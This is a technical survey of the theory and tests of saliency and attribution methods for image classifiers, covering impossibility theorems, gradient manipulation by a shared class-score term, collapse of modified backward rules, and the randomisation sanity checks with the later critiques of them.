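In their set-up, a user sees the attributions and must decide between two descriptions of how the network responds to small changes in one feature, for instance that the score rises with it or that it falls. The user may apply any rule, including a random one. Let $q_0$ be the lowest probability of a correct decision among all the networks that fit one description, and $q_1$ the lowest among those that fit the other. A coin flip achieves $q_0 = q_1 = 0.5$. The theorem is that for every complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP,

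$$q_0 + q_1 \le 1$$

so no rule beats guessing in the worst case.

The theorem assumes that the reference, or at least some of the references if there are several, lies outside the range of small changes in question, as a black reference does for a bright pixel. It also assumes that the set of possible networks includes ones that combine any given behaviour near the image with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models.

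Three networks with a single pixel are enough to show the idea. The pixel's value is 0.75 and the reference is black.

- Network A computes $t$.
- Network B computes $2t$ up to $t = 0.5$ and $1.5 - t$ after that.
- Network C computes $0.75 + 0.5t$ up to $t = 0.5$ and $1.5 - t$ after that.

| Network | Score for black | Score for the image | Attribution | Effect of brightening slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
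| A | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Raises the score |
| B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Lowers the score |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | Lowers the score |

Any method that satisfies completeness must give these attributions. A and B get the same attribution although they respond in opposite ways to small changes in the image, and B and C get different attributions although they behave identically near it. The general proof extends this to many features by keeping the function fixed near the image and changing it far away to give the attribution any desired value. The plain gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B and C, which is correct in each case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether a network responds to a small enough change, though this follows almost directly from the definition of a derivative.

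The theorem rules out a particular inference from the attributions to the network's local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey instead summarize it as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But Integrated Gradients is both complete and linear, so those requirements don't conflict. In the example, 0.75 still correctly measures how far the score has risen from the black baseline.

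A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. They took functions of the form $ax^n - x$, drew $a$ from a normal distribution and compared the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ with the sign of the derivative. With $n = 2$ and references of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers, the signs disagree for about 31% of the functions. They claim in a proposition that the rate exceeds 25% whenever the average of $x^n$ over the references lies between 0.5 and 1. This is too broad as stated, because the rate depends heavily on the reference. A single reference of 0.8 meets the condition, but the signs then disagree for only about 2% of the functions.

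They then trained ten networks on each of several data sets, including MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For 20 test images and a sample of 10 pixels, they varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction and size of the response. On both image sets, Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, as did the local methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME). The local methods did better only on some of the tabular data sets, such as credit records. These experiments therefore give no reason to prefer the plain gradient on MNIST. They also put any method with a black reference at a disadvantage, since most MNIST pixels are black and automatically get a score of zero.

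The theorem does not rule out methods that answer a specific question by running the network many times. One such question is whether changing any of 10 watermark pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where the output moves that much, with no false alarms. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach cannot replace a map of a whole image.

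Other impossibility results depend on correlated features, which are common in images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof uses only the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. If one network uses a pixel and another uses its neighbour, a faithful ranking must differ between the two networks.

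### Adding one function to every class score

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues spares the plain gradient, but a shorter argument does not. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every class score. The probability of class $c$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}} = p_c(x)$$

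so every prediction stays exactly the same. But the gradient of the class score becomes $\nabla S_c(x) + \nabla g(x)$. Since $g$ can be any function, its gradient can draw any picture. With $g(x) = v \cdot x$, the pattern $v$ appears in the signed gradient map of every image.

Integrated Gradients has the same problem when it explains class scores because, by linearity, the new map is the old one plus a map of $g$. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, since the two networks compute the same probabilities but different class scores.

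Lerma and Lucas reply that maps of the probability are unaffected, because identical probability functions have identical gradients. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, they demonstrate this with Grad-CAM on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. They summed the activity at the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied it by 10 and added the result to every class score. Grad-CAM maps of the class score then highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps of the probability did not change. Further training would not remove the addition, because it has no effect on the loss.

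The reply answers the argument about $g$, but it doesn't make probability maps reliable in general. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a tiny, very rapid ripple added to the loss hardly changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. The loss gradient is also close to zero when the network is confident, so small disturbances can dominate it. Another way to remove $g$ is to subtract the average of all the class scores from each score before taking the gradient. This cancels $g$ exactly, and the gradient doesn't vanish when the network is confident, but it now describes how the input affects the class's score relative to the average score.

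### The gradient as a model of the data

If predictions don't determine the class-score gradient, it is puzzling that gradient maps of ordinary networks show recognizable objects at all. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation is that a classifier contains an *implicit density model*, an unintended model of how likely each image is. Define the joint probability of an image and a class as $p(x, c) = e^{S_c(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total 1. Bayes' rule then gives back the usual softmax probabilities. If the classes are equally common,

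$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c) = \nabla_x S_c(x)$$

because $Z$ doesn't depend on $x$. On this reading, the gradient for "cat" shows which changes would make the picture more typical of cats. This is not the same as what makes the network choose "cat" over "dog". Adding $g$ changes how likely the model considers each image overall, without changing how it divides images into classes.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that gradient maps look sensible when the implicit model resembles the real data. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. One network used *score matching*, which adds a term to the training loss that pulls the implicit model towards the data. Another used *anti-score-matching*, which pushes the implicit model away from the data, and another had a penalty on large gradients. To check the implicit models, they generated images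 by repeatedly following each network's gradient and measured how often a separate classifier recognized the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least with maps from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks and most with maps from the anti-score-matching network, as the hypothesis predicts. But the gradient penalty produced the most recognizable images even though it has no term for the data distribution, so smoother gradients may be part of the explanation.

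In a second version of this experiment, all four sets of maps were used to choose pixels for the *standard* network, and maps from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks did better than the standard network's own. One network's gradient can hardly describe another network more faithfully than the other network's own gradient does, so maps probably score well on this test partly by finding the object, whichever network they come from. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using class-score gradients for interpretation where possible, and leave open why standard training produces a reasonable implicit model.

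### Why modified backward rules lose the class

The proof by Nie and colleagues that Guided Backpropagation partly copies the image concerns a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. For a patch $y$ of the image, the map is an average over $N$ filters $w_i$, each with a weight $v_i$ that connects it to the class score:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h(v_i)\, w_i\, [w_i \cdot y > 0] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[h(v)] \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[w\,[w \cdot y > 0]\big]$$

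The last factor is a multiple of $y$, because the responding filters' components perpendicular to $y$ cancel. The first factor is zero for the plain gradient, where $h(v) = v$, and positive for Guided Backpropagation, where $h(v) = \max(0, v)$. The class affects the result only through the weights $v_i$, and averaging removes that effect.

The copying depends on small filters. In a network that connected every hidden unit to every pixel, even 70,000 units gave a worse copy than 64 small filters. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues offer an approximation instead of a full proof, but an experiment on VGG-16 supports it. They altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network called it a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed greatly, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

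Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related fault in LRP's alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which passes down only positive relevance. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units and sends 70% of each unit's relevance to the unit directly below and 30% to that unit's neighbour. If all the relevance starts on the left unit, the left-to-right split is 70 to 30 after one layer and 50.5 to 49.5 after five. If it starts on the right unit, the split after five layers is 49.5 to 50.5. The final split barely depends on where the relevance started, so it barely depends on which class is being explained.

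Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such tables approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into a multiple of the same pattern. The last layers can then change only the strength of the map. Because real networks have a limited number of layers, Sixt and colleagues also measured how close they come to this limit. They started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 for identical patterns. On VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50, most of the modified rules they tested reached at least 0.99. The problem can also occur in shallower networks. With the positive-only rule, the similarity exceeded 0.999999 in a six-layer network trained on small photographs.

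Negative values prevent this collapse if the rule lets them mix with positive ones. The plain gradient and the epsilon rule keep both signs and don't converge. DeepLIFT doesn't converge either, but it did when Sixt and colleagues stopped its positive and negative contributions from influencing each other. The popular combination of the epsilon rule in the last layers with the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers only partly solves the problem. On VGG-16, the last layers could change the brightness of whole regions of the map but not the detail within them. Sixt and colleagues suspect that the fault went unnoticed partly because test images usually contain only one object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object.

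### Five choices behind every attribution

The 2026 taxonomy by Sarpong and Commey sorts the assumptions behind attribution methods into five choices.

| Choice | Question it answers | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | Compared with what? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP |
| Path | Along what route? | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
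| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, occlusion, RISE |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the layers? | LRP, DeepLIFT |

They turn the taxonomy into a ten-item checklist of the assumptions that studies using attributions should report so that readers can recompute and interpret a map. They also argue that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That fits the dispute between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, but a map that barely changes with the class does a poor job of explaining why the network chose that class, whichever axioms one prefers. The five choices also omit the output to be explained, which the taxonomy fixes as the class score, although Srinivas and Fleuret's argument shows that this choice can matter a great deal.

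### What theorems cannot settle about trained networks

The axioms hold for networks with random weights as well as for trained ones. Integrated Gradients divides an untrained network's score among the input features as exactly as it divides a trained network's, so satisfying the axioms is not evidence that a map reflects anything the network has learned.

The negative results of Bilodeau and colleagues and of Srinivas and Fleuret prove that networks with misleading attributions exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Training might instead favour functions that behave similarly near an image and far from it, or class scores that share only a small common part. Few theorems cover the networks that training actually produces. One concerns feature leakage, in which an image's gradient highlights places that indicate the label only in other images, and is best discussed with the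 planted-feature tests.

The results on modified backward rules are the easiest to check because their predictions can be seen in the maps. If a method ignores the later layers, replacing those layers' weights with random numbers should barely change its maps, even though the network can no longer classify anything.

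## Randomisation tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when an experimenter replaces the learned weights with random ones. A 2018 workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that many maps hardly change. Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients disputed the finding the same year. A longer follow-up paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, added a second test and reached partly different conclusions.

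### The workshop paper

The experimenters took Inception v3, a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers one block of layers at a time, from the class scores back to the first filters. After each step they computed new maps and compared them with the originals by Spearman correlation, averaged over 200 images from ten very different classes, including banjos and scuba diving. They did the same with two small MNIST networks, one of them convolutional.

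The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, no matter how much of the network was randomised. For Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient, the correlation with the original map fell at first, then held steady while the middle blocks were randomised. Once the randomisation reached the lower layers, the plain gradient's map changed more than any other method's.

The workshop paper's explanation was that the maps mostly reflect the lower layers, whose behaviour depends more on the network's architecture than on its training. Filters with random weights still respond to local patterns in an image. The paper cites an experiment in which Alain and Bengio identified MNIST digits with an error of 2% from the internal activity of a convolutional network with three hidden layers and random weights. Randomising the weights therefore ruins a network's predictions without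 removing information about the digit from its internal activity, so a map that follows the lower layers could look sensible whether or not the weights are random.

### The reply about black pixels and signs

Sundararajan and Taly re-examined the result for their own method, Integrated Gradients, on MNIST. They traced the high correlations to the workshop paper's analysis, which took absolute values of the scores and included pixels that were certain to score zero.

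Integrated Gradients with a black reference image gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network's weights. Nearly 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, and these shared zeros alone push the correlation between two maps of absolute scores for the same image close to 1, even if the maps come from unrelated networks.

Sundararajan and Taly therefore repeated the comparison on 50 random MNIST images, with and without the black pixels and with and without the signs.

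| Comparison of the trained and randomised networks' maps | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, non-black pixels only | about 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |

Pure noise would produce the correlation of 0.4, even though it looks like partial agreement. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the image, so if the gradient is random, the map is the image multiplied by random numbers. Sundararajan and Taly simulated pairs of such maps and found an average correlation of 0.424 over the non-black pixels, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437.

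A two-pixel example shows where this correlation comes from. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 1 and the other 0.1, and a network scores each by multiplying its brightness by a separate random number between 0 and 1. The brighter pixel scores higher 95% of the time, so two unrelated networks would put the pixels in the same order about 90% of the time. If the random numbers run from −1 to 1 and the scores keep their signs, the brighter pixel is equally likely to score higher or lower, and the two networks agree only half the time. The shared image therefore produces a correlation between absolute maps but not between signed ones.

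Showing the signs of the scores also changed how the maps looked. Sundararajan and Taly drew positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. As they randomised the network in steps, parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative. The trained network's maps tended to mark whole strokes, while those of the randomised networks were broken up. The scores also shrank because, by completeness, they add up to the difference in class score between the digit and a black image, which approached zero as more of the weights were randomised. Ordinary saliency maps don't show this shrinkage because the software rescales every map to the full range of brightness.

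Sundararajan and Taly said that they had not shown attribution methods to be trustworthy. Their reply shows that the high correlation for Integrated Gradients on MNIST is not evidence of whether the method responds to the weights. But a map of absolute attribution values for a digit, computed with a black reference, will look like the digit for almost any network, and people do use such maps. The reply also does not affect the results for Guided Backpropagation, because that method has no reference input.

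### The weight test in *Sanity Checks*

Adebayo and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a larger scale and kept the signs in some of the comparisons. They also added Grad-CAM and gradient times input to the methods. They used three kinds of network:

- a perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, with layers of 2,500, 1,500 and 10 units;
- a small convolutional network with 32 and then 64 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, followed by a layer of 1,024 units and the ten class scores;
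- Inception v3, which has the correct class among its top five guesses for 93.9% of ImageNet test images.

They trained the first two on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST. The perceptron was 98.7% accurate and the convolutional network 99.2%, presumably on MNIST.

*Cascading randomisation* replaces the weights of the top layer with random values, then those of the top two layers, and so on until every layer is random. On Inception this took 17 steps. *Independent randomisation* replaces the weights of one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, which shows whether a map depends on that layer. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. Weights from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

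The first step of the cascade randomises only the connections to the ten class scores. In the perceptron, these are 15,000 of about 5.7 million weights, or 0.3%, but randomising them makes each class score an arbitrary mixture of the units below, so the network can no longer classify anything. If a method explains class scores, its attributions should change at this step.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using Spearman correlation of their signed values, Spearman correlation of their absolute values, structural similarity (SSIM) and *histograms of oriented gradients*. The last method divides each map into squares, records the directions of the edges in each square and correlates the two maps' records. These "gradients" are changes in brightness across the map, not the network's gradients. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and the edge histograms only for ImageNet, because they considered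 the structure of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images somewhat artificial.

To see what a low value looks like, they compared real maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and noise with noise. Every measure averaged close to zero, and the highest average was 0.078. A value well above zero on photographs therefore indicates more than chance agreement. This check does not address Sundararajan and Taly's objection, because random noise contains no block of shared zeros. None of the four measures excludes the black pixels, so the absolute correlations for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are still inflated.

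Sarpong and Commey describe passing the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient for calling a method an explanation. A program that drew fresh random noise for every network would also pass.

### What changed when the weights became random

The plain gradient passed because its maps changed when the weights did. Adebayo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's maps also changed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change on any network or data set, even when all the weights were random. Independent randomisation gave similar results, and the maps from the two guided methods stayed almost the same whichever layer was randomised.

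Adebayo and colleagues trained an Inception v4 network to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They then computed Guided Backpropagation maps of the same X-ray for the trained network and for a copy with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist could not have learned from them how the trained network estimated age.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fell in between. In maps of a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's outline was still visible after the weights in several blocks of Inception were randomised. The absolute correlation, SSIM and edge-histogram similarity also remained high, but the signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people cannot distinguish between networks with the same structure but very different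 weights by looking at such maps.

Which methods pass the test depends on the measure. On Inception, the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients have the same signed rank correlation curves, so this measure does not distinguish them. The plain gradient does better than the other two only on measures that ignore the sign or compare outlines.

Grad-CAM also passed less clearly than the summary suggests. By SSIM, its maps on Inception were among the most similar to the originals, along with those of the two guided methods. This is probably because a Grad-CAM map is an enlarged coarse grid, mostly smooth and often zero over large areas. SSIM compares small windows, and smooth patches look similar even if the bright region has moved.

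Adebayo and colleagues report that Guided Grad-CAM maps do not change under randomisation, but this finding is weak evidence about the method. A Guided Grad-CAM map is the product of the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, so it should normally change if the first changes and the second does not. A NeurIPS referee noticed a related problem in the submitted version of the paper. The Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical to the Guided Backpropagation maps, even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero and the product therefore had to be zero too. The referee asked for the fault to be fixed, but the published paper still reports no change for Guided Grad-CAM.

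The case against Guided Backpropagation is stronger because other work supports it. Sixt and colleagues show that its maps stay identical when the last layer's weights change, as expected from Nie and colleagues' proof that the method partly copies the image. The last layer is also the most informative layer to change, because it turns the network's internal activity into class scores.

### Networks trained on shuffled labels

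In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that one picture of a 3 might be labelled 7 and another 0. No rule connects such labels to the images, but a large enough network can memorise them. The researchers trained each network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. On new images, the networks did no better than guessing.

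Adebayo and colleagues computed maps of the same test images for a network trained on randomly shuffled labels and for one trained on the true labels. If a method's maps look alike for both networks, the maps do not depend on the relationship between images and their labels. Each setting needs a newly trained network, and they ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

Their main example is a handwritten 0 and the small convolutional network. When the labels were random:

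- The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially.
- The Grad-CAM map broke up into less connected patches.
- The Guided Backpropagation map changed visibly, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit.
- In the maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, many scores changed sign, but the 0 was still plain to see.

Someone shown only the last two maps could easily take them for a legitimate explanation of why the network classified the image as a 0. Adebayo and colleagues found the effect strongest on MNIST, which has a black background, and found similar effects on Fashion-MNIST.

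The label test is harder to interpret than the weight test. Another referee of Adebayo and colleagues' paper pointed out that the same features may help a network both to classify an image and to memorise it. This is especially likely on MNIST. A network that has memorised thousands of digits must tell them apart by the position of their strokes, because the margins are black in all of them. A map that highlights the strokes may therefore be correct both for a network trained on the true labels and for one trained on random labels. So although a large change in the label test shows that a method responds to what the network learned, a small change does not rule this out.

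### Why the outline survives multiplication by the input

Randomising a network's weights scrambles the gradient in gradient times input but leaves the input unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues tested the effect of the input without using a network. They took an ImageNet photograph $x$, drew two vectors of random numbers $u$ and $v$, and compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v$, where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The two products were similar even when $u$ and $v$ were very different. Any method that approximates gradient times input could therefore mostly return the input whenever the gradient looks like noise.

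For a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the plain gradient is $w$, so random weights turn the map into white noise. The Integrated Gradients map is $w$ multiplied pixel by pixel by the image, so random weights turn it into a noisy copy of the picture.

Their derivation of the second result contains a slip. For a reference input $x'$, they write

$$(x - x') \odot \int_0^1 w\,\alpha \, d\alpha = (x - x') \odot \frac{w}{2}$$

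The $\alpha$ inside the integral should not be there. The derivative of a linear function is $w$ at every point on the path, so the integral is $w$ and the attribution is $(x - x') \odot w$. For the earlier model $S = 2x_1 + 5x_2$ with two white pixels and a black reference, the score rises by 7, so completeness requires the attributions to sum to 7. The correct attributions, 2 and 5, do so. The extra $\alpha$ halves them to 1 and 2.5, which sum to only 3.5. The slip does not affect the argument, because halving every score leaves the signs and the ranking unchanged.

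One referee attributed the surviving outline to the special role these methods give to the value zero. This role is reasonable for MNIST, where zero means no ink, but the referee saw no reason to treat black differently from grey or white in a photograph. On this view, the choice of zero as the reference is a better reason to avoid multiplying by the input than the outline that results from it.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested whether the multiplication causes the outline by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the factor $x - x'$ while randomising Inception from the top down. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third step onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half as high as for maps with the factor. The team also repeated the label test on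 MNIST. The ordinary Integrated Gradients maps still showed the digit, but the maps without the factor showed almost no trace of it.

DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP also responded to the weights when Kokhlikyan and colleagues removed the factor. The comparisons on photographs average SSIM over only ten images, but the differences are in the direction the explanation predicts.

They also ran the weight test on BERT, a language model, which they used to classify film reviews as positive or not. Integrated Gradients changed as soon as the weights did, with or without the factor. A language model represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers, and the software sums the attributions over that list to get one score per fragment. Positive and negative attributions largely cancel in the sum, and the numbers in the list form no picture that could show through. The surviving outline therefore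 comes from how the method works on images.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the factor. But the attributions add up to the change in score only when the factor is included. Without it, Integrated Gradients is an average of gradients along a path, which measures sensitivity instead of contribution.

Integrated Gradients is right to put all the attribution on the digit's strokes, for a randomised network as well as a trained one. In both cases, only the pixels that are not black can make the network's score for the digit differ from its score for a black image. The digit's outline therefore survives randomisation and is not evidence of what the network learned in training. On MNIST with a black reference, only differences between the attributions of the stroke pixels, including their signs, can provide that evidence.

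### How one random filter can find edges

Multiplication by the input cannot explain the outlines in Guided Backpropagation maps, because that method does not multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues look for the cause in the convolution itself. They analyse a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$, which slides over an image $x$. At each position the network applies a ReLU to the result, and the score is the sum over all positions:

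$$l(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Here $w * x$ is the filtered image. A pixel away from the border lies under the filter at nine positions, so it affects nine units. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position $(i, j)$ is on and 0 if it is off. The derivative for the pixel is then the sum of the filter weights that reach it through units that are on:

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

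The pixel's brightness does not appear in this formula, which depends only on which of the nine units are on. In an evenly coloured region, all nine units receive the same input, so they are all on or all off, and every pixel in the region gets the same derivative. Near an edge, some units may be on and others off, which changes the sum.

A one-dimensional strip of pixels shows this. Suppose that each unit takes its own pixel's brightness, adds twice the left neighbour's and subtracts twice the right neighbour's. The strip is dark (0.2) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and these values continue beyond both ends.

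| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit's input | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit | on | on | on | off | off | on | on | on |
| Derivative | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The derivative is 1 in both the dark and bright parts, except in the four pixels around the step. The map therefore marks the edge, although nobody trained the filter to do so.

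One of the referees called this analysis "rather hand wavy", and it does have gaps. An edge appears in the map only if some units switch on or off there. A filter with three positive weights would keep every unit in the strip on, so the derivative would be the same everywhere, whether or not there was an edge. Fine texture can also leave some units on and others off, so the map may be bright where there is no outline.

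More importantly, the formula describes the plain gradient, which passed the weight test. In this small network, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation are identical. Every unit's output enters the score with a weight of 1, so the backward signal at each ReLU is positive and Guided Backpropagation has no negative signals to block. The example therefore cannot explain why the two methods behave so differently in a deep network.

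In the theory of Nie and colleagues, the contributions of many random filters to the plain gradient largely cancel, but Guided Backpropagation leaves a sum much like the one in the small network, where nothing cancels.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sudden changes in an image's brightness. It uses no network or training data, so neither randomisation test would change its output. Adebayo and colleagues placed its output for three photographs beside the saliency maps of Inception v3, and some of the pairs looked strikingly similar. The closest matches by SSIM came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the methods whose maps had changed least in the tests.

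Adebayo and colleagues also blacked out everything in an image except its edges and recomputed the maps. For Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like those of the full image. The researchers warn of confirmation bias, because edges often fall on the object the network has named. A viewer who sees a bird's outline in the map and "bird" as the prediction will tend to take the outline as the reason for the prediction.

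The referees found the resemblance less convincing. One noted that neural networks do process edges and shapes, so a faithful map might well contain them. Another argued that a network with a single convolutional layer is a combination of edge detection and pooling, so a map full of edges would explain it correctly. These objections are sound, and the resemblance alone would not count against a method whose maps also changed with the weights. Guided Backpropagation's edges remain when the last layer's weights are random, which is the evidence that they come from the picture.

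## Objections to the randomisation tests, and revised versions

Later work disputed two conclusions that the 2018 tests seemed to support: that Guided Backpropagation should be avoided and that the plain gradient is a safe choice. The objections concern the images used in the tests, the measures of similarity, and the assumption that a good map should change as much as possible when the weights do.

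### When the digit is the only thing to find

An MNIST image contains only a digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a correct map of a trained network would therefore highlight the digit. A correct map of a random network might too, because random filters also respond to strokes, so the two maps could look alike even if the method worked perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar problem with ImageNet, where photographs tend to show a single, centred object.

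They describe this as confounding, in which a common cause distorts the apparent effect of one thing on another. The task (a set of images with their labels) determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter tests it on. Their remedy is to average the effect of training over all the tasks $t$ in which the image $x$ could have appeared:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(R(x; M_t) - R(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

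Here $R(x; M)$ is the map of network $M$, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The 2018 test includes only ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit.

How much training should change a correct map depends on the task, and when the task is to name a lone digit, training may change it very little. This argument does not depend on the word "confounding", which is not quite right because both networks get the same image, and that already blocks the route through which the task could distort the comparison.

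Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where the correct maps for a trained network and a random one should differ, and used them to compare the plain gradient with Guided Backpropagation. In the simplest task, they deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. For a whole digit, the Guided Backpropagation maps of the trained network and a random network clearly differed.

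For another task they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Given the same image, both methods highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. The last task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. After further training on these pairs, an ImageNet network reached about 77% accuracy, and both methods' maps marked only the espresso. The maps marked both pictures for a random network and for the ImageNet network before the extra training.

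Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mostly visual. They print example maps but no similarity scores, so readers can't tell which of the two methods passes more clearly. Their trained and random networks also differ in every layer. When a network is trained to recognise shapes, its early filters may learn to ignore digits, and Guided Backpropagation would show this because it depends on which units are active. The experiments don't address the most damaging finding against Guided Backpropagation, that its maps stay the same when only the last layer's weights change. Both results can be true if the method shows what the lower layers respond to but not why the network chose one class over another.

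### Why noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the measurement itself. For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same position in two maps, SSIM is

$$\frac{2 m_A m_B + \varepsilon_1}{m_A^2 + m_B^2 + \varepsilon_1} \times \frac{2 c_{AB} + \varepsilon_2}{v_A + v_B + \varepsilon_2}$$

where $m$ is a patch's mean, $v$ its variance and $c_{AB}$ the covariance of the two patches. $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The covariance appears only in the second numerator. If the means and variances stay fixed and the covariance cannot be negative, the similarity is therefore lowest when the covariance is zero. Binder and colleagues prove that this minimum is at most

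$$\frac{\varepsilon_2}{v_A + v_B + \varepsilon_2}$$

Suppose both patches have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, and $\varepsilon_2$ is 0.0009, its usual value for maps scaled from 0 to 1. Identical patches score 1. Patches with half the maximum covariance score 0.51, and unrelated patches score 0.01. Low similarity counts as success in a randomisation test, so a method that returned random numbers would do almost as well as possible.

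Changing the measure doesn't help much. Binder and colleagues prove the same result for Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps scaled to the same overall size. Unrelated noise centred on zero scores 2 on the second measure, and the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients both scored close to 2 in their experiments. Binder and colleagues attribute these scores to the shattered gradients of deep networks.

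The plain gradient always produces the same map for the same network and image, so if the map changes when the weights are randomised, the new weights are the cause. But the size of the change is a poor measure of quality. A noisy method will score better on the test than a clean one that retains some structure, even if the clean one describes the network better.

### What a faithful map should keep

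The cascading test randomises a network from the top down, so the lower layers stay intact for most of the test. Write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the class score, whatever $g$ is. A faithful method must therefore assign that pixel zero both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike. Binder and colleagues illustrate this with VGG-16, randomising everything above layer 12. The LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and a golfer's ball and flagstick, and still left a lake and grass unmarked.

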